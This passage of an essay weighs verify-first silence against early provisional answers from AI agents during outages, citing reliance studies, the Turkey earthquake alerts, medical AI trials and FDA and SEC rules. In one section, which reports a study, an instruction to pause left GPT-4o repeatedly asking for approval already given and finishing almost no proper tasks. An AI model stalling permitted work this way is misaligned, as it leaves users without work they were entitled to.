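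| Alarm | Failures it caught | False alarms | Response time, all failures | Response time when the alarm was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 seconds | – |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.42 seconds | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.91 seconds | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.88 seconds | 0.37 seconds |

Students whose alarm missed failures complied immediately when it sounded, because it never gave a false alarm. But they kept watching the gauge, and they accepted the alarm's silence in only 5% of the trials in which it had missed a failure.

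Students whose alarm system gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to a real alarm as students with a perfect system, probably because they read the gauge first. Their system never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge whenever no alarm sounded. But they kept looking at it, and they controlled the joystick significantly worse than students with the perfect system. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance. The groups had only seven or eight students each, but the same pattern appeared in a later experiment.

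In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had 60 students search blurred images for the digit 3. A red cue indicated that the digit was there, and a green cue indicated that it wasn't. In two groups, the green cue was right 90% of the time. Students relied on it in the group whose red cue was right 95% of the time, but ignored it in the group whose red cue was right only 75% of the time. Making the green cue less reliable did not change how students responded to the red one.

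If an agent reports wrong causes, people may learn to ignore its silences as well as its reports. A verify-first policy avoids this by keeping false reports rare. But people who trust the agent will be more likely to wait while it is silent, even if it is silent only because it has not finished verifying.

False alarms do not always harm performance this much. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a flying task while an alert helped them watch for collisions. With a more sensitive alert, which gave four false alarms for every miss instead of one, the pilots judged collisions more accurately and flew better. This alert went off in about half of the safe situations, compared with 80% in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. It also missed fewer collisions, so the pilots had better reason to look away from the traffic display.

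### Still checking, or nothing found?

The alarms in these experiments produced their results immediately, so silence meant that they had detected nothing. When a system must verify before it speaks, silence can also mean that it is still checking, and the risk that something is wrong changes from minute to minute.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a service has a fault. An agent investigates for ten minutes, finds 90% of faults and raises no false alarms. If it has reported nothing by the end, the chance of a fault is the chance of a missed fault divided by the chance of silence for any reason:

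(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%

Earlier silences are much less reassuring.

| Time since the agent started | Share of its eventual reports already made | Chance of a fault if it has been silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | None | 20% |
| 5 minutes | Half | 12% |
| 10 minutes | All | 2.4% |

People usually know an agent's record from its completed investigations. If they apply that record from the start, they will estimate the risk at 2.4% when it is eight times as high. Experience may not correct the mistake, because the service is fine four times out of five and holding back usually does no harm.

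*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes over-reliance on automation as a recognised cause of harm, for example when an operator fails to react. The FirstEnergy employee who dismissed a telephone warning because there had been no alarm made this kind of mistake.

### The earthquake alerts in Turkey

Google's earthquake alerts depend on the motion sensors in Android phones. An earthquake sends out a fast wave followed by a slower, more damaging one. Google Research's *Android Earthquake Alerts* explains that a phone lying still can detect the fast wave and notify a server. The server combines signals from many phones to confirm the earthquake and estimate its location and magnitude, then tries to warn people before the slower wave arrives.

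The two alert levels are "Be Aware," for light shaking, and "Take Action," for dangerous shaking. "Take Action" alerts override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting so that they can wake people.

At 4:17 a.m. on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Turkey. According to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*, Google's alert system estimated the magnitude at 4.5 after 7.1 seconds and never raised its estimate above 4.9. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as a magnitude 4.9 earthquake.

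BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that ten million people within 98 miles of the epicentre could have received a Take Action alert, with up to 35 seconds to find safety, but Google sent only 469. The system also underestimated a second earthquake later that day, and heise online's *Google* gives the number of alerts sent for it.

| | Magnitude 7.8 earthquake | Magnitude 7.5 earthquake |
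|---|---|---|
| Early estimate | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| Highest estimate | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| Take Action alerts | 469 | 8,158 |
| Be Aware alerts | About 500,000 | Almost 4 million |

The two earthquakes killed 62,000 people in Turkey and Syria. Nobody knows how many of them a louder alert would have saved. The longest possible warning was 35 seconds, and people near the epicentre, where the slower wave arrives soonest, would have had much less.

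Google's system underestimated the earthquake; it was not holding back a stronger alert while it checked. Waiting longer would have used up the warning time without making the estimate much better. But people asleep near the epicentre lost the same seconds they would have lost to a slow check, and their phones gave them no sign that anything was wrong. A Be Aware alert was little better than silence at that hour because it could not override Do Not Disturb, and anyone awake to read one may even have found it reassuring.

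In July 2023, Google insisted that the system had worked, according to Android Authority's *Android's earthquake alerts may have failed in Turkey* (2023). Google later acknowledged the failure and revised its method for estimating magnitude. Newser's *During 7.8-Magnitude Quake, Google Sent Out Just 469 Alerts* (2025) reports that Google reran the first earthquake with the revised method and found that the system would have sent 10 million Take Action alerts.

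The system has been useful in other earthquakes. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that over three years it detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month and sent alerts in 98 countries. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck Marmara Ereğlisi in 2025, the system detected it in 5.31 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users. The median warning for weak shaking was 56 seconds. That earthquake was far smaller than the one in 2023, so it does not show how the system would now perform in a magnitude 7.8.

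### Advice before or after a decision

People who act while the system is silent decide first and get its advice later. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, compared this order with getting the advice first. They had 316 people spend 20 minutes on logic puzzles, using a set of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. The best answer scored 1 and an acceptable but inferior one scored 0.5. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so it would have averaged 0.70 on its own.

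Some participants saw the AI's advice with the puzzle. Others had to answer first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. About half worked under time pressure, with one countdown for the whole session and another of 60 seconds for each puzzle. The table gives the results for this half. Overreliance is the share of the AI's inferior or wrong recommendations that participants matched.

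| Under time pressure | Time per puzzle | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 44 seconds | 0.51 | – |
| Advice first | 41 seconds | 0.74 | 59% |
| Decide first, then advice | 55 seconds | 0.76 | 44% |

Participants who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster and almost as accurate (the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant). At these average rates, someone would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes if they saw advice first, 17 if they decided first and 14 if they got no advice. In work where many small decisions matter equally, early advice is better, even from an AI that is often wrong.

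The drawback of showing advice first is that people in a hurry copy more of the AI's mistakes. Without time pressure, overreliance was 41% with advice first and 36% when people decided first, a difference that could be due to chance. With advice first, time pressure raised overreliance to 59%. If one mistake can do great harm, as in the choice of a treatment, it may be worth taking the extra 14 seconds to have people decide first.

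The effect of seeing advice first also varied between people. Swaroop and colleagues split the participants into those who copied bad advice more often and those who copied it less. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the half who copied more scored 55% with advice first and 70% when they had to decide first. The other half did about as well either way and were faster with advice first. This analysis was exploratory, but participants' tendency to copy in the first ten minutes predicted their tendency to copy in the second ten. An operator could therefore ask only the people who copy more to commit to an answer before they see the agent's.

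People can also keep hurrying after a deadline is removed. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the clocks on and off every five minutes. Once participants had worked with a clock, they tended to stay fast after it was switched off.

These participants were members of the public solving puzzles that contained all the information they needed. Engineers in an outage have years of experience but lack much of the evidence, and they can rarely change an answer without consequences.

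### Doctors who stopped looking

People may also stop consulting a system even when it is ready to answer. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* trial of Shaked, a system built on several language models. The trial followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the system. Doctors' use of it fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift.

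If a doctor had a 50% chance of opening the system at the start of a shift, that hourly decline would reduce the chance to about 21% after four hours and 7% after eight.

Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events, so the system was not obviously bad. Slowness doesn't seem to be the reason either, since Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports that Shaked identifies complex or unusual cases within seconds.

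Yesil blames fatigue, but the figures would look much the same if doctors got busier later in their shifts or if later cases needed less help. The decline over four weeks might also reflect fading novelty. The odds of doctors using the system were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they chose to use it where it was worth the effort.

They may have been right. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and a 9.4-minute reduction in consultation time was not statistically significant. The developers had told Ynetnews that Shaked shortened waits for specialist consultations by 25 minutes.

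The trial suggests that doctors may become less willing to wait for a verify-first system as their shift goes on. A doctor who won't open a fast system in the eighth hour is unlikely to wait a minute for a slow one. An operator that measures doctors' patience only in the morning could set the system's time limit too high for the night.

### When the answer comes too late

A bypass usually involves more than one decision. In the payment scene, suppose the engineer who proposed restarting the database goes ahead and restarts it at 2:22. While it restarts, a colleague tells customer support that payments will be back by 2:30. Another pauses the queue of waiting orders so they don't flood the database when it returns. At 2:26 the agent reports that it has confirmed the software update as the cause.

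If this answer had come at 2:20, the engineers would only have had to undo the update. Now they must also correct the message to support and decide what to do with the queue. The restart may have erased temporary records needed to confirm the cause. It may also have reduced the errors for a minute or two, which would make the agent's correct answer look wrong. Because the agent tested the system before the restart, a strict verify-first policy might require it to test again, which would start another silence.

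The engineers now need stronger evidence to follow the agent. Before the restart, they only had to think its explanation likelier than their own. Suppose that switching to the agent's repair would save $20,000 if the agent is right and nothing if it is wrong, while undoing what they have already done would cost $12,000 either way. Switching is worthwhile only if:

chance that the agent is right × $20,000 > $12,000

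They should therefore be more than 60% sure before undoing their work. A confirmed answer may meet this standard when a guess would not, so the check recovers some of the value lost to the delay. But if undoing the work would cost more than $20,000, even certainty would not justify it.

People may also give a late answer less weight than it deserves. Swaroop and colleagues cite research suggesting that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation after working to reach their own decision. They also cite experiments in which people usually relied less on an AI's advice when they had less time to revise their answer after seeing it. In an outage, a late answer is likely to reach people who have already worked out a decision and have little time to revise it.

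### When bypass costs nothing

Bypassing the system does no harm if people would have made the same decision with its answer. The Copenhagen dispatchers, for example, recognised cardiac arrests about as often and as quickly without the alerts. In the earlier formula for the break-even wait, the extra loss from each bypass is zero when the engineers' own guess is as good as the agent's. If their guess is better, they are better off not waiting.

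A large trial in Kenya suggests this can also be true of language models. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised clinical officers at 16 primary care facilities to work with or without a language model's help, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The help was safe but did not significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days. If officers had skipped the advice because it was slow, their patients would probably have lost little on average, though the advice may have mattered a great deal in a few cases.

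People sometimes misjudge whether they need help. The students who searched for the digit 3 would have scored higher if they had simply followed the cues, even when one cue was right 95% of the time and the other 90%. In the puzzle experiment, by contrast, participants who copied bad advice less often did better than both the AI alone and people working without the AI.

An operator can find out whether the agent's silence does harm by recording what people decided before it answered. The operator can then compare those decisions with the agent's answer and with the cause that investigators eventually established. If people were right as often as the agent, the operator can let them act first and have the agent check afterwards. The silence is harmful if people were often wrong in cases the agent got right.

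### Who answers for the decision?

The engineer who restarted the database is responsible for that choice, but the fair way to judge it is by what the engineer knew at 2:22. The operator is responsible for the silence because it told the agent to name only confirmed causes and gave it no deadline for speaking. The agent had identified the update as a likely cause within a minute, so the operator bears more responsibility than it would if the agent had known nothing useful until 2:26.

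The engineer will probably get most of the blame. The log records the restart beside the engineer's name but doesn't show the agent's ten minutes of silence. A reviewer who compares the restart with the agent's final report may conclude that the engineer ignored good advice. A doctor could face the same accusation if a hospital's records show an AI recommendation but not when it reached the screen. An operator can prevent this by logging when each answer became visible and any tentative conclusions the agent had reached when people acted.

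The people affected may not know that an alert was missing. A family in southern Turkey could not tell that their phones should have sounded, and only Google had the server's estimates. In its 2023 statement to Android Authority, Google called the alerts a "supplemental" service, which implies that people should not depend on them alone, but it still had to explain why they failed. The Decoder reports that Google took nearly two years to disclose the failure, and quotes Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines: "I'm really frustrated that it took so long." During that time, people in other earthquake zones could not consider the failure when deciding how much to rely on their phones.

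## Can an agent say something useful before its checks are done?

An agent can speak early and keep checking, so an operator does not have to choose between an unchecked answer and silence. There are several ways to design such an agent, and each can go wrong.

### Saying when the next message will come

An agent can at least post a status message, such as "Still testing whether the 2:04 update caused this. Next message by 2:16." The engineers then know that the agent is still working, and they can weigh the wait against the harm the outage is causing.

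It is hard to predict when a check will finish. Suppose each round of checking takes three minutes and succeeds 60% of the time, and the agent repeats it until it succeeds. The average check then takes five minutes, but an agent that promises an answer in five minutes will miss its deadline 40% of the time, because only one round fits. If it promises an answer in nine minutes, it will meet the deadline about 94% of the time. An agent can more safely promise when it will send its next message, since it can always report that the check is still running. A separate program should post a warning if that message does not appear, because a crashed agent cannot post one itself.

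Signaling only "please wait" seems to achieve little. In the virtual reality experiment by Maslych and colleagues, 54 people each talked to nine characters and rated each character on six points. The characters covered every combination of the three delays with no signal, the icon and sound, or the spoken phrase and gesture.

When nothing covered the delay, participants rated characters that took 6.5 seconds to reply significantly worse than those that took 1.5 seconds on all six measures: speed, engagement, general impression, discomfort, competence and willingness to talk again. The phrase and gesture made the 4-second and 6.5-second replies seem faster, but did not significantly improve any of the other five ratings. The icon and sound improved none.

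| Delay before the reply | Chosen as favourite | Chosen as least favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 31 | 9 |
| 4 seconds | 12 | 12 |
| 6.5 seconds | 11 | 33 |

None of the signals told people what the character was doing or when it would finish, so the experiment does not test a proper status message. Participants were also not under time pressure. Maslych and colleagues cite earlier work on text chats in which people in a hurry were frustrated with a slow partner even when they could see a typing indicator. They also suggest using plain signals where accuracy matters, because a humanlike manner may discourage people from questioning the answer.

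### Giving a provisional answer

Unlike a status message, a provisional answer gives the engineers the agent's guess in addition to their own. To be useful, it should include the evidence, how sure the agent is, and what would prove it wrong. For example, if the agent says, "I would drop this if servers without the update are failing too," four idle engineers can check those servers, and one of them may settle the question before the agent does.

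How sure the agent needs to be depends on what people will do with the answer. In the earlier example, a correct diagnosis saved five minutes and a wrong one wasted fifteen, so a report helped only if it was right more than 75% of the time. If the agent instead proposes undoing the update, and a correct proposal still saves five minutes but a mistaken one wastes only three, the required accuracy falls to 3/(5 + 3), or about 38%. An agent that is 60% sure should therefore propose undoing the update, but should not tell the team to rebuild a database on the same evidence.

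Warnings that an answer is unconfirmed tend to get lost when people repeat it. An engineer who reads "Unconfirmed: the update caused the failure" may tell customer support that the update caused it, and support may tell customers the same. The doubt is a little harder to drop when it is part of the claim, as in "the update probably caused the failure". A percentage such as "70% sure" is useful only if the agent is right about seven times in ten when it says that.

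### Letting a fast model answer first

An operator can also run two models at once, a fast one that answers immediately and a slower one that checks. *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) describes a version of this in which a "Talker" keeps up the conversation while a "Reasoner" plans, calls tools and writes its conclusions to a shared memory. The Talker reads whatever is in the memory, which may be out of date. In the paper's sleep coach example, the Talker can chat using old information but has to wait for the Reasoner when the user needs a plan.

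Ro and colleagues found that answers commonly stayed the same after a check, so the early answer will often stand. When it doesn't, people may act on it before the correction comes. Suppose the fast model is right 80% of the time, the slow one is always right, and people's own guesses are right half the time. If the system waits for the slow model before answering, 30 people in 100 act without an answer, and 15 of them make a mistake. If the fast model gives its answer first and the same 30 people act on it, 6 make a mistake.

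But having an answer may encourage more people to act early. If 75 in 100 do so, 15 will make a mistake, as many as under silence. If more than 75 do, the early answer causes more errors than it prevents. It may still be worth giving, because those who act early and are right save time. An operator can tell whether the early answer is adding errors only by recording when people act.

Two models from the same family may also make the same mistake. The slow model then confirms the fast model's error, and people trust the wrong answer more than they would have trusted the fast answer alone.

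### Keeping the best answer ready

Some programs can stop at any moment and give their best answer so far. Dean and Boddy named these anytime algorithms in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988). The medical program Protos worked similarly. Such programs suit uncertain deadlines because nobody has to know beforehand how long the engineers will wait.

Many checks give no result until they finish. Russell and Zilberstein showed in *Composing Real-Time Systems* (1991) that repeated runs can solve this problem if a method can work to any time limit set in advance. The system runs the method with a limit of one minute, then two, then four, then eight, and keeps the last finished result. These runs end after 1, 3, 7 and 15 minutes. The worst moment to interrupt is just before a run ends. For example, someone who demands an answer just before minute 15 gets the result of the four-minute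 run, which had a little over a quarter of the elapsed time. After the first minute, the last finished run has always had at least a quarter of the elapsed time.

An agent built on a language model can imitate an anytime algorithm by writing down its leading explanation after every query, so that an engineer can read it at any time. But anytime algorithms work best when their answers improve steadily, and an investigation's answers may not. The leading explanation can be the update after one query, the database after the next, and the update again after the third, so an engineer who looks twice may see two different answers. Showing how long the current explanation has stayed the same and which tests it has passed would help the engineer decide whether to rely on it.

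### One check, then a decision

If only one or two facts are in doubt, a limited check may be enough. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian built such a check into the software around the agent. Before any tool runs, a program checks that no required detail is missing and that the system is in the expected state. A separate model then judges whether the user has approved the action. They compared this approach with a written instruction to pause when necessary and with no policy. Each model got the 120 tasks that lacked something, plus 24 in which everything was in order.

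| Model | Unsafe actions blocked: no policy / instruction / enforced check | Proper tasks completed: no policy / instruction / enforced check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 83% / 90% | 79% / 4% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 76% / 90% | 29% / 8% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 82% / 91% | 46% / 63% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 63% / 88% | 92% / 83% / 75% |

The instruction made GPT-4o safer, but the model completed only one of 24 proper tasks because it kept asking for approval that the user had already given. With the enforced check, it completed 22. An operator that writes "always verify first" in an agent's instructions could get an agent that keeps verifying instead of doing the task. Llama, however, completed fewer proper tasks with the enforced check than without any policy. With only 24 such tasks, differences of two or three may be due to chance.

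A check with a time limit needs a rule for what the agent does if time runs out before it has an answer. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want the agent to tell a person what it tried, which condition it could not confirm and what that person has to decide. If the time limit is too short, the agent will hand over most of its work. Suppose 60% of checks finish within two minutes and 90% within five. With a two-minute limit, the agent hands four cases in ten to a person, who may be busy with the outage, compared with one in ten under a five-minute limit.

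### Limiting the harm while the checks run

An agent that cannot yet identify the cause can still propose a holding action. A good one limits the harm whichever explanation is right, and it preserves the evidence. Switching the shop to a backup payment provider does both if the fault is in the shop's connection to its usual provider or in its software for that provider. Restarting the database would not do both. Holding actions also have drawbacks for as long as they last, so somebody has to decide when to end them.

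In October 2026, many organisations at once took the costly precaution of going offline because of two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Researchers using AI had found the flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, which could let an attacker take over a server. 阿利恩 Alion (2026), in *PHP2Shell漏洞風暴 BBC多個節目網頁暫時下線*, relays a BBC report that word leaked on social media on 20 October, which forced the PHP Foundation to publish its fixes early, on the 21st. Security agencies advised anyone who could not install the fixes immediately to consider going offline.

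Many organisations took services offline. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, shut down supporting services until it could safely repair them, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026). Pages for BBC programmes, including *Doctor Who*, became unreachable. McElroy's *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (2026) lists the BBC among those rushing to protect their services, though Alion notes that the BBC did not at first confirm the reason. None of the 32 British government services taken offline had been hacked, according to Ingham's *Minister says 32 government services offline over PHP security flaw* (2026). Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) reports that banks and airlines in Japan also took services offline.

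Constantin reports that Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by the next day. But German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed, and the vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said it had expected attackers to be much faster. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against decoy servers a researcher had set up to be easy targets, but there was still no mass attack. Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls and a breach of a network linked to the American government in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*.

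Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether this was a real emergency or an overreaction. The small number of known breaches does not answer this, because attackers cannot break into a site that is offline, and nobody knew on 21 October how hard the flaws would be to exploit. It is fairer to judge each organisation's decision by what it could have estimated at the time. Suppose a site loses $2,000 for every hour offline, needs ten hours to install the fix, and would lose $1 million if attackers took it over. Going offline costs $20,000, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a takeover in those ten hours is above 2%.

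A less disruptive stopgap can change whether a site should go offline. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Cloudflare began filtering out attack traffic at 3:02 a.m. UTC on 21 October. If such a filter stopped four attacks in five, going offline as well would prevent only the remaining fifth, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance of a takeover without the filter was above 10%. A site with good filtering and many users therefore had reason to stay online, while one with sensitive records and no filter had reason to go offline.

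The harm to Wikipedia's readers seems to have been modest. EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026) puts the number of outage reports at about 3,200, which the foundation did not link to its repairs. The foundation's status page marked the work complete at 0:30 UTC on 22 October. Someone who needed a bank or a government service that day may have lost much more. Like Barclays, an organisation that closes its site has an incentive to wait too long, because its users bear much of the harm.

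### Does an early mistake stick?

The main argument for silence is that people may never fully abandon a wrong first answer. They look for evidence that supports it, start repairs based on it and pass it on to others. If a correction cannot undo all that, the agent would have done better to wait.

Wrong advice can do great damage. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assess ten past patients for signs of an imminent emergency. They worked with and without three AI aids, which offered predictions, explanations or both. The AI improved their performance by more than 50% when it was most accurate and worsened it by roughly 100% when it was most misleading. The harm occurred with all three aids, so showing people the evidence will not necessarily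 protect them from an agent's wrong conclusion.

That experiment measured the effect of wrong advice that nobody corrected. Psychologists have studied corrections separately. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned flammable materials in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the materials to explain the fire. They did so less when the correction also gave another cause, such as arson. People seem reluctant to give up an explanation when they have nothing to replace it with.

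Overall, corrections work fairly well. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections left only a small part of the false claim's effect. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the mistake, and worse when they came late or when people had heard the false claim several times. An agent should therefore correct itself quickly, in the place where it made the mistake, and say what it now believes. Most of this research used news stories and written accounts, and none of it involved people repairing a live system.

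In an outage, actions are probably harder to undo than beliefs. An engineer who accepts the correction at once may still be halfway through the wrong repair. Unit 42, a team of security researchers, was slow to retract a claim in the PHP case. On 23 October it linked an attack on a European government agency to the new flaws, then withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in, according to SC Media UK. By then, other agencies had had plenty of time to act on the claim.

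The objection is strong when the agent is often wrong and people will respond in ways they cannot reverse, so the agent should not name a cause early in those cases. The objection is weaker when silence leaves people to make their own guesses, such as the attack theory at Cloudflare, which can be just as hard to give up. An agent that is unsure of the cause can also report only what it has observed. It will have to retract observations less often than explanations, though observations can also mislead, as the doubled requests misled Claude.

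### An outage at minutes 1, 4 and 12

Suppose the shop's payments fail again at 2:10 p.m., and this time the agent's first suspicion is wrong. The agent has read-only access, so the engineers have to make any changes.

At minute 1, the agent writes: "Card payments began failing at 2:10. Because of the timing, I think there is about a 60% chance that the checkout update released at 2:04 is the cause, but I have not confirmed it. I am now checking whether servers without the update are also failing, which would mean I am wrong. Switching to the backup payment provider would limit losses and is easy to reverse. I recommend against restarting the database because that could erase evidence. I will send another message by 2:14."

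The engineers switch to the backup provider, and one of them is preparing to undo the update but has not started. At minute 4, the agent writes, "Correction: the 2:04 update is probably not the cause. Servers without it are failing at the same rate, so please don't undo it. I'm now about 85% sure the cause is an expired security certificate. Our usual provider has rejected every request since 2:10, when the certificate expired. To test this, someone needs to install a new certificate on one server. I'll send another message by 2:22, whether or not the test is finished."

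An engineer installs the certificate and asks when customer support can announce that everything is normal. The agent replies that it can't say until the test ends. At minute 12, it writes, "I've confirmed that the expired certificate caused the failure. The server with the new certificate has completed 50 test payments without an error, and the others still fail. The new certificate is ready to install everywhere if one of you approves. Keep the backup provider until payments have worked for ten minutes. The update was not involved, so support should correct any message that blamed it."

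An agent under a strict verify-first policy would have sent only the last of these messages, possibly later, because an engineer ran the deciding test at the agent's request. The early mistake lasted three minutes and did little damage because the agent proposed a step that was safe under either explanation. If an engineer had undone the update at 2:12, the team would have lost a few minutes. If undoing it would have erased orders, the agent should have asked the engineer to wait for the 2:14 message.

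### What the operator should log

To find out whether early messages help, an operator can record when each one appeared and when people acted. Four measures cover most of what the operator needs.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first usable statement | Minutes from the alarm to the first message that somebody could act on | An agent can improve it by posting vague messages early |
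| Late answers | Share of the agent's answers that people could first see after they had made the decision | It leaves out incidents in which the agent never answered |
| Bypasses | Share of decisions that people made without an answer because none had come | Some bypasses do no harm, because people decide just as well alone |
| Retractions | Share of provisional answers that the agent withdrew, and how long each had stood | A low figure may mean that the agent waits too long to speak |

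"Servers without the update are failing too" should count as a usable statement, but "I am investigating" should not. A person can check the count by judging a sample of messages. The operator should also look at the slowest tenth of incidents, because averages hide the worst cases.

Retractions are a normal result of speaking early. If the agent gives 20 provisional answers and says it is 70% sure of each, about six should prove wrong, though anything from two to ten could easily be chance. No retractions would suggest that the agent answers only when it is surer than it reports, or that it doesn't correct its mistakes. The operator should also count the retractions that came after somebody had acted on the answer, since those are the ones that did harm.

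For each pause, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian would also record the time, the tool the software blocked, the condition the agent could not confirm, the user's message, the agent's next action and its outcome. If one condition causes most of the long pauses, the operator may be able to supply the missing fact in advance.

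## Do laws and rules ask for a check first or a fast answer?

American regulators expect companies to show that medical software for urgent decisions works before they sell it, and expect stockbrokers to run an automatic check on every order. European lawmakers require an early report of a serious incident, even if it is incomplete. These rules all separate the checks that must come before somebody acts from those that can wait, though nobody wrote them for an AI agent that pauses to check its answer.

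### Medical software for urgent decisions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016, Congress exempted software that advises health professionals if it meets four criteria, which FDA interprets in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms and test results. It must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the professional review the basis of its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that fails any of these criteria is a device, and its maker may need FDA's permission to sell it.

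Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because, in FDA's view, the professional is unlikely to have time for that review. FDA is also concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, which increases when people have no time to consider other information. Similarly, in the puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people who saw the AI's advice first copied more of its mistakes when they were in a hurry. FDA's definition of automation bias also covers people who fail to act because the software did not prompt them, so it includes misplaced trust in a system's silence.

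FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The revision moved the treatment of urgency from the third criterion in the 2022 version to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, concludes that the overall approach to urgent software remains the same.

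The move matters because FDA has also changed how it treats software that fails the third criterion by giving a single recommendation instead of a list of options. FDA now intends to leave such software alone if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Urgent software cannot benefit, because it fails the fourth. FDA's March briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), gives the example of a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA would leave this program alone, but would regulate it if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours. Similarly, FDA would leave alone a program that recommends care for chronic back pain, but not one that recommends care for acute pain after an injury.

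Covington points out that FDA has not defined "time-critical". At the briefing, FDA officials said that some predictions about the next 24 hours could still qualify for the exemption, and that use in acute care does not by itself make a program a device. Even an alert can qualify if the professional has time to consider its basis. But FDA lists software that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis as a device.

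Sepsis alerts show why the line is hard to draw. Epic's second sepsis model typically warns hours before onset, which would give a doctor plenty of time to review the alert. But some patients are already seriously ill when the alert comes, which can leave the doctor no time to review it. Epic cannot know in advance which alerts will come late.

The time left for review also depends on how fast the software is. If a doctor has to decide within ten minutes and a language model spends eight of them checking its sources, the doctor has two minutes to judge the result. More thorough checking by the software can therefore make its answer harder for a person to check. FDA's test depends on how urgent the decision is, so it seems to treat this model the same as one that answers in five seconds.

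Regulation of time-critical medical software shifts much of the checking to before the sale. The maker tests the product so that the doctor can act on an alert without reviewing everything behind it. This works best for a model that does one narrow task the same way each time. For an agent that investigates each patient differently, good average results in a study are weaker evidence that its answer for a particular patient is right.

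### Checks that take less than a microsecond

In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which ended what traders called "naked" access. Some brokers had been giving customers this access by letting them send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity without any checks. Brokers must now have automatic controls designed to reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset financial limit, has a price or size that looks wrong, or seems to duplicate another order.

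The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives an example that shows why the check has to come first. If a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and staff take two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Some firms asked to count only completed trades towards their limits. The SEC refused, because a firm can take on too much risk before the trades are complete. Brokers must count orders as they send them, although they may discount orders that are unlikely to result in a trade if they keep testing their estimates of that likelihood.

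The SEC's advice on dividing a limit shows how a broker can make a check faster by making it cruder. A broker that allows a customer $1 million of orders across five exchanges can set a limit of $200,000 on each. The check at one exchange then needs no information from the other four. But the check will reject a $300,000 order even if the customer has sent nothing to the other exchanges.

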